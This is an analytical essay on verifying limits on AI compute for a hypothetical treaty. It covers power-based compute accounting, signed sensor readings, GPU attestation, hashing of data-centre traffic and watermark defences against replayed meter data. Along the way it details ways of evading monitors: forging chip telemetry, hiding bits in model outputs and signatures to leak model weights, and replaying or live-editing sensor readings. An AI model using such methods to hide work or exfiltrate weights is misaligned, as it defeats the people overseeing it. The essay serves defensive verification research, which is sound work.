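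At least one term must therefore come from an independent measurement, though one is often not enough. If inspectors weigh only the closing stock, the state can understate its receipts by M. In the Iraqi growth-media case, foreign suppliers' records established how much Iraq had imported, and hospitals' small needs limited how much it could claim to have used. At the data centre, an external meter would measure the electricity supplied, but the operator could still exaggerate how much its declared work needed, so the inspectorate would have to check that too. The operator should also have to file its figures before it learns the meter readings or which records the inspectorate will check.

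Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Accountancy Verification*, ask whether an inspectorate should use the operator's figures at all, since inspectors are there because the operator might falsify them. One reason to use them is that they are more precise. The operator measures every item in the balance (IAEA, 1982), and Burr and colleagues note that its measurements are typically more accurate than the inspectors'. An inspectorate that relied only on its own sample would avoid falsified figures but have a larger error. If it accepts the operator's figures after checking them with D, it gains precision but also accepts any falsification too small for D to detect.

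### Looking for invented numbers

Another approach is to check whether the figures themselves look made up. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the share beginning with the digit d follows Benford's law, log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. A forger who uses all nine first digits equally often, about 11% each, will stand out.

A forger who knows Benford's law can fabricate data that passes tests based on it. Kazemitabar (2021), in *Double-Crossing Benford's Law*, generated 1,320 fictitious income entries and 760 expenses for an imaginary company, keeping the entries within chosen limits and the totals within about 5% of his targets. Both sets passed three standard tests. The simplest method is to draw random numbers y uniformly between two whole numbers and record 10^y. A perfect fit can be suspicious, but a forger can add some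 irregularity.

In *Robust inference under Benford's law*, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) developed tests to detect customs fraudsters whose figures follow Benford's law only in the first digit. The tests also use the remaining digits. In one EU country, they flagged several traders whose first digits looked normal. Barabesi and colleagues present such a result as grounds for closer inspection, since it does not establish fraud with certainty.

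Digit tests would work on few of a data centre's records. If every unit draws between 500 and 650 kilowatts, all genuine readings begin with 5 or 6 and so don't follow Benford's law. The tests might work better on purchase amounts or the lengths of computing jobs, which vary more widely.

Too little scatter is a more useful sign. If declared and re-measured values normally differ with a standard error of 5%, about a third of the differences should exceed 5%. The probability that none of 30 would do so by chance is roughly 1 in 90,000. Such a result may mean that the operator copied expected values and changed them slightly, or learned the inspectors' readings in advance. The IAEA's 1982 manual includes tests of variance, randomness and the shape of the distribution, but only as supplements to the main tests of MUF and D.

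A careful forger can pass these tests as well, by drawing errors from a random-number generator with the right spread. The operator also has years of genuine records to imitate. The tests are still worth running because they take little effort and catch careless forgeries, like the whale lengths that bunched at the legal minimum.

### Accounting for computing

Compute accounting, the search for computing that declared work does not explain, applies the same bookkeeping to chips. Baker and colleagues describe three ways for an inspectorate to do it:

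- count the hours during which chips were active, and subtract the hours an efficient operator would have needed for the declared work
- estimate the total number of operations from power consumption, and subtract the declared operations
- check that each chip's pattern of power use matches its declared work

Chips rarely run at full speed, which makes it difficult to check declared work by counting chip-hours. Their utilisation, the share of theoretical peak performance they achieve, ranges from below 1% to about 90%. If the inspectorate assumes 50% but an honest operator achieves 40%, the declared work accounts for only 80% of the chip-hours. The unexplained 20% is twice what a hidden threshold run would need. If the inspectorate assumes 40% but the operator secretly achieves 50%, the operator has a fifth of its chip-hours free for other work. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the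 best utilisation achievable in practice and helping honest operators reach it, perhaps with compensation.

For the estimate from power, the inspectorate would multiply the power at each moment by the number of operations the chips perform per joule, and add up the results over time:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × (operations per joule) dt.

A few ordinary meters could measure the whole site's power use, but inspectors would then have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip avoids most of the error from that subtraction, but would require thousands of instruments and probably redesigned servers.

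An operator can overstate its declared work to hide undeclared work. It might declare the same job twice, or submit code that includes calculations it never ran. Baker and colleagues expect the second method to be harder to counter.

### How much computing a power reading can miss

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work could escape the power-based method. It is about how much computing took place, whereas Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of a data centre were about recognising training from the shape of its power trace.

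Every operation uses energy, so total energy limits total work. But the energy per operation is partly the operator's choice. Transistors use energy when they switch, and multiplying zeros switches fewer of them than multiplying varied numbers. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the same 16-bit operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. A cheater can run its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. The inspectorate cannot object, because honest work might have used just as much. The most that energy allows is

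hidden operations = (range of declared cost × declared operations + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation.

The hidden operations that use the least energy, on 8-bit whole numbers, take 0.51 picojoules each. If declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, the first term allows hidden work equal to (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 × 0.42 = 0.90 of that capacity, and the uncertainty about idle power adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. Hidden work must also fit into the remaining 58% of the time. The chip runs 8-bit operations at twice the speed of 16-bit ones, so there is room for 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. This is the worst case, because more declared work would leave less free time, and less declared work would reduce the energy that could mask hidden work.

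A power reading therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared format. That figure is an upper limit, and it assumes the operator can achieve the most favourable value in every range at once. Kimpson and colleagues also built a real attack that hid work equal to 41% of capacity by matching an honest run with a cheating run that used the same energy. The true worst case for this chip lies between the two figures.

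This undermines the 85% detection rate calculated for the data centre, which assumed that the error in the declared work's power was random, with a standard error of 1 megawatt. In these measurements, the energy needed for the same number of declared operations varied by a factor of two. The operator could choose where in that range to be, so averaging cannot remove the uncertainty.

Re-running the declared work helps because it removes most of that choice. The inspectorate repeats the work with the same data on its own chips and measures what it costs, so the operator can no longer pass off cheap work as expensive. The range of 1.09 picojoules shrinks to the difference between the two sets of hardware, which Kimpson and colleagues assume is 0.05. Further assumptions lower the limit again:

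| What the inspectorate knows or assumes, cumulatively | Limit on hidden work, as a share of chip capacity |
|---|---|
| Total power, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the AI model layers tested | 0.071 |
| The chip's idle power never falls to that of an unused chip | 0.059 |

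Clock speed is a serious obstacle because a faster clock needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, by a factor of about 1.5 over the normal range. If the inspectorate does not know how fast the operator's chips ran, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 1. Nobody can yet measure clock speed reliably from outside the chip, though an antenna beside the rack might be able to.

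Kimpson and colleagues consider 8-bit whole numbers impractical for training a frontier model. If the hidden work has to use a 16-bit format, the limit is 0.66 from power measurements alone and 0.23 with re-running. Their paper gives no limit for a whole data centre, where an operator could also choose how to spread work among its chips. If 0.23 applied to each of the site's 100,000 chips, and each had a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hidden capacity could complete a threshold run in 50 days. At 0.059 it would take about 200 days. The 50-day figure is pessimistic because it assumes that hidden operations use only as much energy as multiplications by zero, and useful operations use more.

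The measurements come from the internal energy counter of one model of chip. An external meter would widen the limits, because it would have its own calibration error and would also pick up power lost in conversion and cooling. The limits also depend on the inspectorate receiving the readings that its meter actually took.

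## What authentication proves about a sensor reading

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, spent much of his career trying to ensure that inspectors receive the readings their instruments actually took. The problem arose from proposed bans on nuclear tests. A seismometer detects a small underground explosion best from nearby, so the monitoring side wanted instruments on the territory of the state it was checking. That state would control the ground around them, the power supply and the data link.

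Encrypting the data would have stopped the host from usefully altering it, but also from reading it. No government would happily let a foreign instrument send coded messages from its soil. The Soviet Union regarded monitoring of military activity without disarmament as equivalent to espionage, according to a 1985 book by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The host therefore had to be able to read everything the station sent without being able to forge any of it. After nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons (1988) announced a complete technical solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*.

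### A signed reading, step by step

Suppose a seismometer takes 40 samples a second and sends a message every ten seconds. Each message contains 400 samples, the station's name, the time and a counter that goes up by one each time. The sensor runs the message through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number called a digest. Changing a single sample gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same digest.

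The sensor then signs the digest with a private key, a secret number that should never leave its sealed housing. In RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the private key is d, and everyone may know the two numbers n and e:

signature = remainder of digest^d ÷ n

digest = remainder of signature^e ÷ n.

With n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and a digest of 4, the sensor computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by computing 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the digest. If the host changes a sample and the digest becomes 5, the signature no longer matches it. A real n has more than 600 digits, and no one has published a practical way to work out d from n and e with an ordinary computer.

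| Element | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Accidental damage going unnoticed | Deliberate changes, because anyone can compute a new hash |
| Signature from a key in a sealed sensor | Forgery or alteration by anyone without the key | Forgery by someone who has copied the key |
| Time stamp inside the signed message | Sending last month's message as today's | Giving the sensor's clock a false time |
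| Counter inside the signed message | Dropping or reordering messages unnoticed | Cutting the link openly |
| Public verification | Either side lying about whether a signature is valid | Registering the wrong public key at the start |

The clock is a weak point because many sensors take the time from satellite navigation signals, and the host controls the area around the antenna. The inspectorate also has to record the public key (n and e) when it installs the sensor. Otherwise the host could substitute its own sensor and key pair, and every signature would pass verification.

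### The test-ban network

The network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 signs its data in much this way. The treaty has not entered into force, but most of the 321 planned monitoring stations already operate, and organisations in the host country usually run them. Equipment at a seismic station digitises the sensor's signal and signs it in short blocks, each with its own time stamp. Each block can also carry warnings that someone has opened the equipment housing or the vault, or that the clock has lost its satellite signal.

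An international data centre in Vienna checks the signatures against the stations' registered public keys. Member states can also obtain the raw data, so they do not have to rely on the centre's interpretation.

### A true record of the wrong thing

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed a particular message. If the key is safe, the message came from the sensor, but the signature does not verify what the sensor was exposed to. In 1966 the United States set off a small nuclear explosion in a large underground salt cavity, which weakened the seismic waves by a factor of about 70. An authentic, signed record of those waves would have made the explosion look far smaller than it was.

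At the 100-megawatt data centre, the operator could run a second cable around the meter or put a photograph in front of a camera. It could also feed an old signal into the sensor's input, and the sensor would sign it with today's date. In Kimpson's experiment, the operator cannot touch the current probe but can still corrupt the reference data.

Simmons stated that his solution assumes a sound measuring system already exists and deals only with forgery, modification, retransmission and other manipulation of the data. Seals, inspections and the choice of where to put the sensor have to ensure that the measuring system is sound.

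### Who builds the sensor and who holds the key

If the inspectorate builds the sensor, the host may suspect that it contains a hidden transmitter. If the host builds it, the inspectorate may suspect that somebody kept a copy of the private key. Anyone with a copy can forge readings, so an inspectorate that had one could invent an explosion, and a host that had really tested a bomb could claim that the inspectorate had invented it.

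Simmons's answer was to chain together two or more authentication channels, each contributed by a different party. In a modern version, the host's unit and the inspectorate's unit would each sign every reading. Each party has to trust only its own unit, and a forger would need every party's cooperation. A state caught cheating could try to discredit the evidence by publishing its own private key and saying that anyone might have forged the data, but the other party's signature would still be valid. An outside arbiter could check both signatures.

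Two signatures do not address the host's worry about espionage, however, because a signature can contain a hidden message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. He discovered it in 1978 while examining a scheme for monitoring missile silos, in which sensors would report whether silos were occupied without revealing which ones. Ten hidden bits could identify one silo among 1,000, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

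The Digital Signature Algorithm, a later American standard, gives a clear example. Each signature uses a fresh random number k and consists of two numbers, r and s. The first is calculated from k, and the second is

s = (digest + x × r) ÷ k,

where x is the private key and the arithmetic uses remainders, as in RSA. Someone who knows x can rearrange this to get

k = (digest + x × r) ÷ s.

If the sensor's builder kept a copy of the private signing key x, the sensor could use a secret message as k, in place of the random number each signature normally uses. The host would see an ordinary reading with a valid signature. In the original Digital Signature Standard, k could hold almost 160 bits, so a sensor signing every ten seconds could leak about 170 kilobytes a day. Without a copy of x, the builder can still have the sensor try different values of k until the last few bits of r, one of the two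 numbers in the signature, match part of a message. Hiding eight bits this way takes 256 attempts on average.

The simple form of RSA shown above closes this channel because each digest has exactly one valid signature. The host would still have to look for messages hidden elsewhere, such as in the exact timing of the sensor's transmissions. If a protocol needs random numbers, the two sides can generate them jointly.

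### Why operators can forge chip telemetry

An AI chip's own readings have much less protection than a seismometer's. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The readings pass from the chip through a driver and a software library to the monitoring program. The operator administers the computer that runs all three, so it can install a library that reports 300 watts whatever the chip is doing, and a signature added at the end of this chain would authenticate the false reading.

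A chip's power readings are good when nobody interferes. Rahman and Tajdari compared a chip's reported power with a wall meter and found that, under ordinary workloads, the two rose and fell almost one for one. An inspectorate would mainly need a way to get equally good readings from a machine that its opponent administers.

The usual proposal is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of a processor meant to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how an outsider can check an enclave through a process called attestation. The manufacturer burns a unique secret into each processor. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software that the enclave depends on and puts the hashes in a report, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The enclave also creates a new key pair and includes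 the public key in the report, which ties later messages to that enclave. The inspectorate compares the hashes with those of the monitoring program it approved.

The AI chip needs its own report. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) regularly requests a signed report from each machine stating that its chips are genuine Nvidia hardware running in the protected mode with memory encryption on.

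Attested telemetry would show the inspectorate that an approved program collected the readings and that nobody altered them afterward. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that enclaves might eventually attest that a developer's total training compute had stayed below a threshold. But that total would cover only the chips that report, so an operator could leave 10,000 of its 100,000 chips unregistered and every signature from the other 90,000 could still be valid. Monfared and colleagues also note that current attestation establishes which software and hardware are present, but not how heavily the operator uses the chips.

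*Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon both offered enclaves on rented machines, but that neither company's main service for running AI models let customers verify that a model was running inside one.

### The manufacturer as a third party

Attestation moves much of the trust from the operator to the chip's manufacturer. CENSUS, a security firm, tested protected machines with Intel processors and H100s in Google's cloud. The basic attestation worked as expected, but outsiders could not independently verify some of the firmware that everything else depended on, and the signing process concentrated trust in the vendors. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how Nvidia's system works from scattered sources because the company publishes no full specification.

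Trusting Nvidia and Intel may be reasonable for a company renting cloud machines. But China would find it much harder to accept a treaty monitor whose signatures depend on keys held by American firms, and the United States would presumably find it just as hard to trust Huawei. Simmons's chained signatures are hard to apply here because a second party can't add its own secret to a chip that someone else has already made.

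Physical access is at least as serious a problem. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's enclaves, and Monfared and colleagues cite a practical, low-cost attack on Nvidia's protected mode. Nvidia does not claim that the mode withstands advanced physical attacks. A host state would have the chips in its own building for years and a national laboratory to work on them. If it extracted a signing key from one machine, it could authenticate any reading it liked. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, sees enclaves as a possible way to monitor AI while preserving users' privacy, but is unsure whether their security assumptions are acceptable. Those assumptions look too optimistic for a treaty between rivals unless inspectors also guard the machines.

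### Asking the chip to prove itself

Monfared and colleagues propose a method in which an outside computer sends the chip a puzzle containing fresh random numbers and times the answer. A chip busy with other work answers late. The method doesn't rely on counters or enclaves. On an Nvidia T4, an older and much smaller chip, running a language model alongside the puzzle slowed the answers, and a larger model slowed them more.

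Another version reserves part of the chip's memory. The inspectorate fills it with random data that the operator cannot compress, then asks at unpredictable times for a calculation that needs the data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for other work, fetching it causes a delay of roughly

delay = size of the data ÷ speed of the connection.

For 10 gigabytes over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, the delay would be 0.2 seconds.

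Monfared and colleagues call these measurements indicators and do not claim they are proofs. Their method can identify the model of chip that answered but not the individual chip, and they accept that an operator might pass a puzzle to an identical one. In a data centre with 100,000 identical chips, a few thousand idle ones could answer on behalf of those doing prohibited training, unless the inspectorate challenged every chip at once.

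### Recording hashes first and asking questions later

Hashes allow a different approach, in which the inspectorate collects very little data at first and the operator commits itself to the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, applies it to the cables that connect a data centre with the outside world:

1. A device on each cable copies the passing traffic and computes a hash of each block.
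2. Only the hashes go to the inspectorate, and both sides record when they arrived. The operator stores the originals.
3. Later, the inspectorate picks blocks at random and demands the originals.
4. The operator sends them to a separate, secure computing facility, which hashes them again and compares the results with the record.
5. The facility re-runs the declared AI model on the recorded questions to see whether it produces the recorded answers. The inspectorate learns the result without reading users' conversations.

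The sampling works because the operator must commit to all the blocks before it learns which ones the inspectorate wants. If it knew earlier, it could prepare convincing versions of those blocks. The number of blocks to check is the same as for a log of records, provided that the re-run exposes every false block it receives. The treaty would have to treat a missing original as a failed check, because otherwise the operator could withhold incriminating originals and claim they were lost.

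Cankaya and colleagues also try to avoid any processor that both sides must trust, because a 2026 survey they cite found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture would suffice against a highly capable opponent. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectorate. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving, the same assurance Simmons wanted for the host of a seismic station.

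The operator might also hide messages in outgoing traffic to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. Internet traffic contains many fields that a sender can fill almost freely, such as the starting number of a connection. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a number before both reveal theirs, and the device combines the two bit by bit. The result is truly random if either number is. The device also holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.

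### What the hashes would miss

The tapped cables show what enters and leaves the data centre. They do not directly detect a secret training run inside it, and the aim is to stop the results from getting out. The largest remaining leak is through the AI model's answers. Because of small rounding differences, a re-run does not always reproduce an answer exactly, so the checkers have to tolerate some deviation. An operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word).

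This adds up quickly. If each of the site's 100,000 chips produced 2,000 tokens a second, the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume for a fully used cluster, the leak would be

100,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 20 million bits a second.

At that rate, the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example could be leaked in under eight hours. This is a worst case, which assumes that every chip is serving users and the operator controls all the answers. The metal enclosures that MIRI proposed against other hidden channels would not block this one. Software that makes AI models give exactly repeatable answers already exists and could shrink the leak towards zero, but the operator would have to use it and log its settings in detail.

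Faked breakdowns leak much less information. An operator can cut off an answer at a chosen point and blame the hardware. If answers run to 8,000 tokens, the choice of stopping point conveys about 13 bits. At the failure rate Cankaya and colleagues assume, the site would have about 48 breakdowns a day. Together they could carry about 620 bits, or a text message of fewer than 80 characters.

The equipment should be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. The operator also has to store the traffic, which could reach 3.5 petabytes a day because sending each token in its own small package adds about 200 bytes. At an assumed $20 a terabyte, storing a year of uncompressed traffic would cost around $25 million, less than half a percent of the price of the site's hardware.

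Nobody has built the complete device. The designers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans up traffic at full speed, but they assumed that one party controlled it. The design also depends on data having no other way out of the building, such as by radio or along the power lines, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to physical monitoring. They want specialists to attack the finished system before anyone relies on it. The design does not limit hidden messages coming in, because users' requests can contain almost anything, so an operator could disguise instructions for a secret training run as ordinary questions to a chatbot.

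## Replayed sensor readings and how they are detected

A meter that signs its readings will also sign an old signal if the operator feeds one into its input, and the counters and time stamps will look normal. Inspectors therefore have to examine the readings themselves to detect the replay. The best-documented replay of sensor readings was carried out by Stuxnet, malicious software that infected the control system of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

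### What Stuxnet replayed

The older of Stuxnet's two attacks on the plant's centrifuges raised the gas pressure inside them. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reports that it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and played them in a loop during the attack, so that the control-room staff and the automatic alarms would receive normal readings. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found the same recording step when they reverse-engineered the code. The software first waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about a month.

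The later Stuxnet attack, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, suspended the program that normally updated the speed readings, so a display would have gone on showing the last values. Because centrifuges normally run at constant speed, the frozen numbers would have looked right. Popular accounts usually attribute the replay to this later attack, and Langner calls that the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

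The effect on the plant is less certain. McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether the pressure attack succeeded. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, writes in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that a major problem hit at least 11 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) between November 2009 and late January 2010. By then the attackers had moved on to the speed attack, and Langner warns that the plant's troubles in 2009 could have had another cause. The code proves that somebody built a replay to deceive the Natanz staff, but nobody has shown that it hid damage.

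Stuxnet's makers had to break into the plant, but under an AI treaty the deceiver would be the operator, who would already have access and years to collect recordings.

A 21-second loop is also a crude forgery, because the small random fluctuations in the readings repeat exactly. An inspectorate that kept all its past readings could search them for such repeats with almost no effort. The operator would need a recording that the inspectorate had never received to get past that check, perhaps one from the operator's own meter on the same cable.

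### Why replayed readings look normal

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli published the standard model of a replay attack in 2009, a year before anyone identified Stuxnet. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares the attack to burglars playing back old security video while they work. The attacker only needs to know that the system should be in a steady state, not how the system works.

The usual alarm in such a system compares each reading with a prediction. A computer model predicts the next reading from recent readings and from the instructions sent to the equipment, and the detector takes the difference, r. Over ten readings it adds up

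g = (r₁ ÷ σ)² + (r₂ ÷ σ)² + … + (r₁₀ ÷ σ)²,

where σ is the normal size of the difference. If only random noise separates the readings from the predictions, g follows a chi-squared distribution. It averages 10 and exceeds 18.3 in 5% of cases, so an alarm set at 18.3 has a 5% false-alarm rate.

Suppose σ is 0.5 megawatts at the 100-megawatt data centre. If the site steadily draws 1 megawatt more than predicted, each term grows by (1 ÷ 0.5)² = 4 on average, so g averages 50 instead of 10 and the alarm almost certainly sounds. But if the operator hides the extra draw by replaying readings from a comparable period last month, when the site was compliant, the differences from the predictions are no larger than usual. g still averages 10, and the alarm sounds 5% of the time, the same rate as at a compliant site.

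When a replay starts, the model's predictions do not quite match the readings, because the recording does not continue exactly from the last live reading. In a stable system this mismatch dies away, because the model bases each prediction on the readings it receives and soon starts to predict the recording. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) concludes that the chi-squared detector is then useless against replay. The detector works only in an unstable system, where the mismatch keeps growing. The attacker can also shrink the mismatch by choosing a recording made under similar conditions, as *DynaMark* (2025) assumes in its analysis of machine tools. At a data centre that serves users, a recording from the same hour of the same weekday would be a sensible choice.

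*A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS* (Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra, 2022) describes an experiment on a small but real water distribution system. An attacker diverted water while replaying old readings from every sensor and valve that the detector used, and the detector failed to detect the attack.

### Adding a secret signal

In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue that a defender who only analyses incoming data can fail against an opponent who knows the system, and should act on the system instead. Mo and Sinopoli do this by adding a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to the instructions sent to the system. Live readings must then show the effects of that signal, while an old recording shows the effects of an earlier signal or of none.

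In a simplified system with a single reading,

new reading = a × last reading + b × (planned instruction + e) + noise.

Here e is the secret random addition, and b is the strength of its effect on the reading. The detector knows e and includes it in the prediction. When the readings are live, the difference r is just noise. During a replay the planned instructions cancel out, because the controller computes them from the same recorded readings, and what remains is

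r = old noise + b × (old e − current e).

The differences become larger than normal and correlate with the current secret signal. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) notes that detection can work even if the attacker knows the signal's statistics, as long as its actual values stay secret.

A larger signal is easier to detect but disturbs the equipment more. For the data centre, with σ at 0.5 megawatts, ten readings and a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives these detection rates:

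| Typical effect of the secret signal on site power | Chance that ten replayed readings trigger the alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 0.25 megawatts | 27% |
| 0.5 megawatts | 81% |
| 1 megawatt | 99.6% |

An inspectorate that could not get permission for a large signal could use a small one and wait for more readings. Sinopoli describes the same choice, in which the defender accepts either delay or poorer control to reach a given detection rate.

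The model assumes that effects are proportional to their causes, which is only roughly true of power use in a data centre. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the method to systems where this assumption fails, but tests it only in simulation.

### Detection rates in experiments

Ahmed and colleagues tried a watermark on six consumer tanks in the water system. They varied the opening of each inlet valve at random between 25% and 45% and checked whether the flow meter showed the changes. The detection rate depended on how many readings they used for each test:

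| Readings per test | Detection rate, five of the tanks | Detection rate, sixth tank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67–88% | 53% |
| 60 | 72–91% | 57% |
| 120 | 89–100% | 60% |
| 250 | 100% | 71% |
| 500 | 100% | 81% |

Quoting only the 100% would be misleading, given the result for the sixth tank. Even a "small" signal may need to be fairly large, since minor changes to the valve did not register on the flow meter at all. Ahmed and colleagues did not test an attacker who replays readings recorded while a watermark was already running. An inspectorate that used the method routinely would give the host state many chances to make such recordings, so its detector would have to check for the signal's current values, not just for a watermark of the right general kind.

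The other experiment with clear numbers involved video. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026), a robot's controller received colour and depth images from another run while the robot kept moving. The detector caught none of 30 replays until a secret signal was added to the robot's movements, after which it caught 29 of 30, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. With so few trials, the true detection rate with the signal could be as low as about 83%.

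*A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) reports that engineers have also used watermarking on a laboratory process system, a transport testbed and a real self-driving vehicle. Unlike an inspectorate in a foreign data centre, these engineers all controlled the equipment they were protecting.

A watermark can also help distinguish cheating from breakdowns, which would matter to an inspectorate deciding whether to accuse a government. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) compares the chi-squared detector with one that checks the readings specifically for the watermark. When a sensor developed a fault, the chi-squared detector raised an alarm, but the other detector did not, because the faulty readings still contained the watermark.

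### The signal already in the power grid

Every alternating-current grid naturally produces something like a watermark. The grid's frequency is nominally 50 or 60 hertz, but it rises slightly when generators supply more power than users draw and falls when they supply less. These fluctuations are usually a few hundredths of a hertz. Nobody can predict them exactly, and they are nearly identical across the grid at any moment.

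Recordings pick up traces of the mains electricity supply. Microphones catch the hum of electrical equipment, and many lamps flicker at twice the mains frequency, 100 or 120 times a second. A camera taking 30 frames a second can't follow the flicker from frame to frame, but many cameras expose each image row by row, so one with 1,000 rows can sample the light up to 30,000 times a second.

*A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) proposes using the mains frequency to catch duplicated surveillance footage. Software extracts the frequency from the camera's audio, while another instrument measures it directly from the mains. The software then correlates the two over a sliding time window, and a low correlation suggests that somebody has inserted old frames. The study reports that experiments confirmed the method. *Detecting the Presence of ENF Signal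 in Digital Videos* (2019) offers a way to find the mains signal in the picture.

The comparison needs a fairly long clip. One frequency estimate a minute for half an hour gives 30 values. If these were independent, an old clip would reach a correlation of 0.8 with today's frequency by chance less than once in a million attempts. In practice each minute's frequency resembles the previous minute's, so the 30 values contain less information than independent ones would, and inspectors would want a longer recording.

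The inspectorate could keep its own frequency log from any socket on the data centre's grid, even in a neighbouring country if the grid crosses the border. The external power meter measures the mains frequency directly. Indoor camera footage is harder to match because good LED lamps hardly flicker, and backup power systems that convert the supply to direct current and back can generate their own frequency. A site that runs on its own gas turbines has no grid frequency to match. In such a building, a missing match would prove nothing unless the inspectorate had installed a suitable lamp on an ordinary mains circuit.

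Mains frequency also differs from a watermark in that it is not secret, so the operator can measure it as easily as the inspectorate can, remove the old flicker from a recording and add the current one. A camera that signs its images prevents editing after the picture is taken, but the operator could still put a printed photograph in front of the lens, where the room's lamps would make it flicker correctly. Frequency matching is an inexpensive test that catches careless replays, but a state laboratory could probably defeat it.

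### Random challenges at the 100-megawatt site

A treaty version of the watermark could use the chips. At random times, the inspectorate would choose ten of the site's 174 eight-rack units and tell the operator to pause them for ten seconds. If pausing a unit cuts its power draw by 400 kilowatts (an assumed figure), the site's meter reading should fall by 4 megawatts.

If each ten-second average has a random error of 0.5 megawatts, the difference between the averages before and during the pause has an error of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 megawatts. If the inspectorate raises an alarm whenever the fall in power is less than 2 megawatts, an honest site fails about 0.23% of challenges, and an unedited recording passes about the same percentage. At one challenge a week, an honest site would have a false alarm about once in eight years.

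One challenge a week would be enough to catch a simple replay. A threshold training run needs the whole site for 29 days, and the operator would have to replay inference readings for all of that time to hide the pulsing power draw of training. With challenges arriving at random, on average every seven days, the probability that none arrives during the run is

e^(−29 ÷ 7) = 1.6%.

Splitting the run into short sessions would not help the operator, because exposure to challenges depends only on the total replay time. Using a tenth of the site for 290 days would expose the operator to about 41 challenges.

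### A host that answers live

An operator that expects challenges would edit the recording. On receiving the instruction, it could subtract 4 megawatts from the old readings for ten seconds and pass. The inspectorate could install its own large electric heater behind the meter and switch it on at random, without giving notice. But the operator could measure the current in the heater's cable and add the heater's load to the recording as it played.

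Watermarking is generally vulnerable to simulation. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) notes that a dishonest sensor that knows the instructions can simulate the system and report convincing readings without looking at the real output. Keeping the watermark secret is supposed to prevent this. Rubio-Hernan, De Cicco and Garcia-Alfaro (2016), in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, find that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme catches only attackers who do not try to learn how the system behaves, and fails against those who work out a model of it. A host state is well placed to work out such a model, because it owns the system and can experiment on it for years.

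Short deadlines help only a little. *MoSign* (2026), a scheme that identifies virtual-reality users by a coded pattern in their movements, rejected every replay that arrived outside its time window. But the window allowed about ten seconds for differences between clocks, and the design does not try to stop someone who relays a live response. An inspectorate 5,000 kilometres away must allow about 50 milliseconds for a signal's round trip through optical fibre, and a computer can add two power readings in far less than one millisecond. Timing the response with a sealed device at the site would remove the network delay, but power supplies smooth out sudden changes, so even a genuine response takes a moment to appear.

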